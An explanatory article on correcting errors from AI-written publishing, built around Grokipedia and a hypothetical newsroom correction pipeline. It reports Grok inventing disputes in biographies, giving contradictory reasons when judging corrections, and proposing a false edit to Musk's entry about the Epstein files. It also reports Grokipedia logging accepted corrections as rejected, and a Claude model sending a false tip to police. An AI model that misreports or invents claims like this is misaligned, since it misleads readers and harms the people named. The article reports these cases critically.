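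Copying from Wikipedia also creates false confirmation. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had dropped all 22 references. A chatbot that cites both encyclopedias for the origin of the word "Monday" has only one source. The Monday article mentions Wikipedia, but some copied passages elsewhere on Grokipedia don't. The entry on an Indian power station gives no credit and repeats Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996".

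Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but 1,615 times as much traffic, so AI tools cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia relative to each site's traffic.

Search engines can reduce this spread. Peec AI, which tracks websites' visibility in AI search, reported that Google began ranking Grokipedia lower in late January 2026, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI features cited it less at the same time. It attributes the drop in citations to chatbots finding their sources through search engines. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported further falls in April. But a lower ranking affects accurate articles as much as false ones and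 leaves the errors uncorrected.

#### Getting an entry corrected

*New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage looked up his own Grokipedia entry in January 2026, three months after the site's launch. His basic biography was accurate, but *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026) lists several invented disputes in the entry. In one, a *National Review* writer accused him in August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. The articles in question didn't exist. In the real dispute, Savage had criticised the *National Review* writer, who conceded the main point.

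A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont asked Grok to correct the entry and gave it Savage's blog post as evidence. Grok refused because the request was too vague and Savage, the entry's subject, had self-published the post. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, accepts this as a reasonable general policy, but no authoritative source will ever state that an invented event didn't happen.

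Belmont then challenged only the claim about selective quotation and added a Justice Department press release about the plea. According to the claim, Savage had quoted the plea agreement on 30 July, but the agreement didn't exist until 19 August. Grok deleted the claim. It also called the blog post reliable because it came from the subject, the same reason it had earlier given for calling the post unreliable. Savage later got Grok to fix or delete most of the other false claims.

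Grokipedia made no decisions on suggested edits after 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages for *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* and found 13,002 suggestions waiting for a decision. Users had complained on social media within weeks, but xAI made no announcement. Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date showed no changes to the text. Even the entry for Musk's own company SpaceX did not mention its stock market launch on 12 June.

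The record of earlier corrections was also unreliable. After what seems to have been a mass rewrite on 14 March, the log listed many accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of the ten launch-week corrections to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were marked as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

Updates resumed in late September after a five-month pause. In November, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in his own 5,600-word entry, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up. A second entry confused Adair, who founded PolitiFact, with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word article about Adair had no errors.

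### A correction, step by step

People named in false claims are often the first to find them, but an agent's error can go unnoticed in a message that only the recipient sees. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the error became known only two months later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

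Suppose that two days after the site publishes the bridge story, the council's clerk emails to say that the repairs will cost €240,000. The pipeline first records the challenge and links it to the claim. A program could also reopen every source after an hour and again after a day, and automatically open a challenge if a page has changed or disappeared.

Next, the pipeline freezes the article, so no agent can edit it, send it to other sites or use it as a source until someone settles the challenge. Readers see a note that the cost is in dispute. If the claim could do serious harm, as an accusation of fraud could, the pipeline hides it in the meantime. It also keeps a copy of the original version as a record of what the site published.

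Then it looks for other articles with the same fault. The claim records allow searches that the articles' text alone wouldn't:

| Search of the records | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Claims that give the repair cost as €420,000 | The bridge story and the evening newsletter |
| Claims that depend on that cost | A column stating that the repairs cost three and a half times the yearly bridge budget |
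| Claims based on the same item in the minutes | A later article with the right cost, which needs no change |
| Claims with a number that isn't in their source passage | A story that put a school roof at €130,000 instead of €310,000 |

A search of the articles for "420,000" would find only the bridge story and the newsletter. It would miss the column, which doesn't contain that number, and the school roof story, whose only connection to the bridge is that the same agent swapped the digits. The last search will also flag correct calculations, so a checker has to review the results.

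Without such a search, publishers tend to fix only the page that someone complained about. In July 2025, *The Economic Times* published a fake apology attributed to the chief executive of the company Astronomer. Dawes found that some versions of the story later gained a "fact check" deep in the text while others stayed unchanged. Tobitt reports that Peter Vandermeersch, the former Mediahuis executive, realised late in 2025 that two of his posts contained AI-generated quotations but didn't correct them. Searching his other posts then could have uncovered the remaining AI-generated quotations months before *NRC* did. *Ars Technica* did review its recent work after its retraction and reported no further problems.

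The correction itself should appear at the top of the article, at the same address:

> **Correction, 27 February:** The bridge repairs will cost €240,000. This article originally gave the cost as €420,000, which was wrong.

The correct figure comes first because a model may read only the first line, or mistake the old figure for the new one. One of Redazione Zero's corrections was for a misinterpreted fact-check. For the invented quotation, the note could say that the council has no member named Marta Lind and that the site has no source for the remark. That would give anyone who finds a copy the kind of evidence Savage lacked, a statement from the original publisher that something didn't happen.

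The site then notifies everyone who received the article through a feed and asks search engines to read the page again. It also has to look for uncredited copies, which it can do by searching for the wrong figure. Any page that puts the Mill Street repairs at €420,000 probably got the number from this site. The site asks those publishers for a correction and keeps a record of each request. Some won't reply, but the record at least shows that they were told.

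Finally, the publisher changes the gate that let the error through. If the checker never opened the minutes, a stricter instruction to the writing agent won't help. The publisher can add the bridge story to its set of planted errors and test whether the new gate catches it. It can also run accurate stories through the gate to make sure the change doesn't cause many more false alarms.

### What a publisher can't recall

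Even a perfect correction doesn't reach every copy of an error. A chatbot may answer from a stored copy of the old page until its system reads the page again, or it may answer without looking at any page. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that most answers ChatGPT gave to logged-out free users involved no search. A corrected web page can't affect those answers until a new model is trained on it.

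A publisher also can't remove a sentence from a model that has already trained on it. The model's developer could train a new version, but the new training data might contain the correction once and the error three times. One article about a bridge will rarely affect a large model much, but an invented quotation from a well-known expert could have more effect if dozens of sites copy it.

Readers are the hardest to reach with a correction because most people who saw the bridge story won't open it again. Some who see the correction may still remember the higher figure. If the site sent the original story as a notification, it can send the correction to the same phones. Newspapers historically had little practice at issuing corrections, since those Maier studied corrected fewer than 2% of their flawed stories.

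### Waiting or correcting quickly

A delay before publication affects every article, including the accurate ones, while a correction is needed only when something is wrong. Let q be the probability that an article contains a harmful error, c the share of such errors that the delay would catch, H the harm that would remain even after a quick correction, and d the cost of the delay. Waiting is better when:

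q × c × H > d

Suppose one story in 100 contains a harmful error and waiting an hour would catch half of these errors. The wait is then worthwhile only if the harm that remains after a correction is more than 200 times the harm of publishing an hour late. A wrong opening time for an exhibition won't do that much harm, but a false report that an airline is bankrupt easily could, since United lost three-quarters of its market value within seven minutes of the posting. Delaying a flood warning could lead to deaths, so it may be better to publish on thin evidence, state how thin it is, and correct any errors quickly.

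The value of c depends on what the pipeline does while it waits. An hour spent looking for a court filing or a statement from United would probably have shown that the story was old. Jankowicz could not object to the quotation before she had seen it, so an hour's delay would have helped her only if somebody had used it to contact her or look for the quotation's source.

Quick correction also depends on someone noticing the error quickly. United, which had a press office and a collapsing share price, issued its denial in 23 minutes. Jankowicz took a day, and Savage found his entry after three months. A publisher that plans to rely on corrections should therefore measure the whole time from publication to correction. A promise to answer complaints within 48 hours doesn't cover the time before anyone complains.

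A publisher can also combine the two by publishing on its own site at once but holding back notifications, feeds to other sites and search indexing for an hour. Regular readers get the news without delay, and if they spot an error, there are fewer copies to correct. This wouldn't have helped in the United case, where one posting on a financial service was enough to cause the harm.

### Who should rule on complaints

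On Grokipedia, Grok both writes the articles and judges complaints about them. This makes review fast. In the first months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes, according to Tow Center data cited by DiResta and Robertson. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own.

Those rates don't show whether the decisions were right, and some of the suggestions were bad. On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding a statement to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the latest batch mentioned him several times. A model that misread the evidence when it wrote an article may well misread it again when someone complains, for the same reasons that two AI checkers often make the same mistakes.

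At Redazione Zero, a person makes the final decision on corrections. Complaints are much rarer than claims, which limits the cost of reviewing them. DiResta and Robertson's sample contained 225,496 suggested edits, about 95,000 of them from people. Reviewing the edits from people at ten minutes each would take almost 16,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. The full site would need more, but a newsroom that publishes 30 articles a day would need far less.

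Software can still handle much of the correction process. If someone disputes a quotation and the claim record contains no source for it, a program can remove the quotation immediately. The publisher made the claim and should be able to support it, so the person complaining shouldn't have to prove a negative, as Grok first required of Savage. If the record contains a source, the program can show the source, the complaint and any newer evidence to the person who decides.

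If every disputed claim were removed, a landlord could get an accurate report about unsafe flats taken down just by denying it. The software should therefore remove a disputed claim automatically only if it has no recorded support. It could add a note to the others saying they are disputed, but a person who didn't build the pipeline should decide whether to change them. Salmeri rules on complaints about a system he designed, so he has some reason to believe it was right. An outside editor or a press council could hear appeals, and a public log of complaints and decisions would let readers see how often the publisher sides with its own software.
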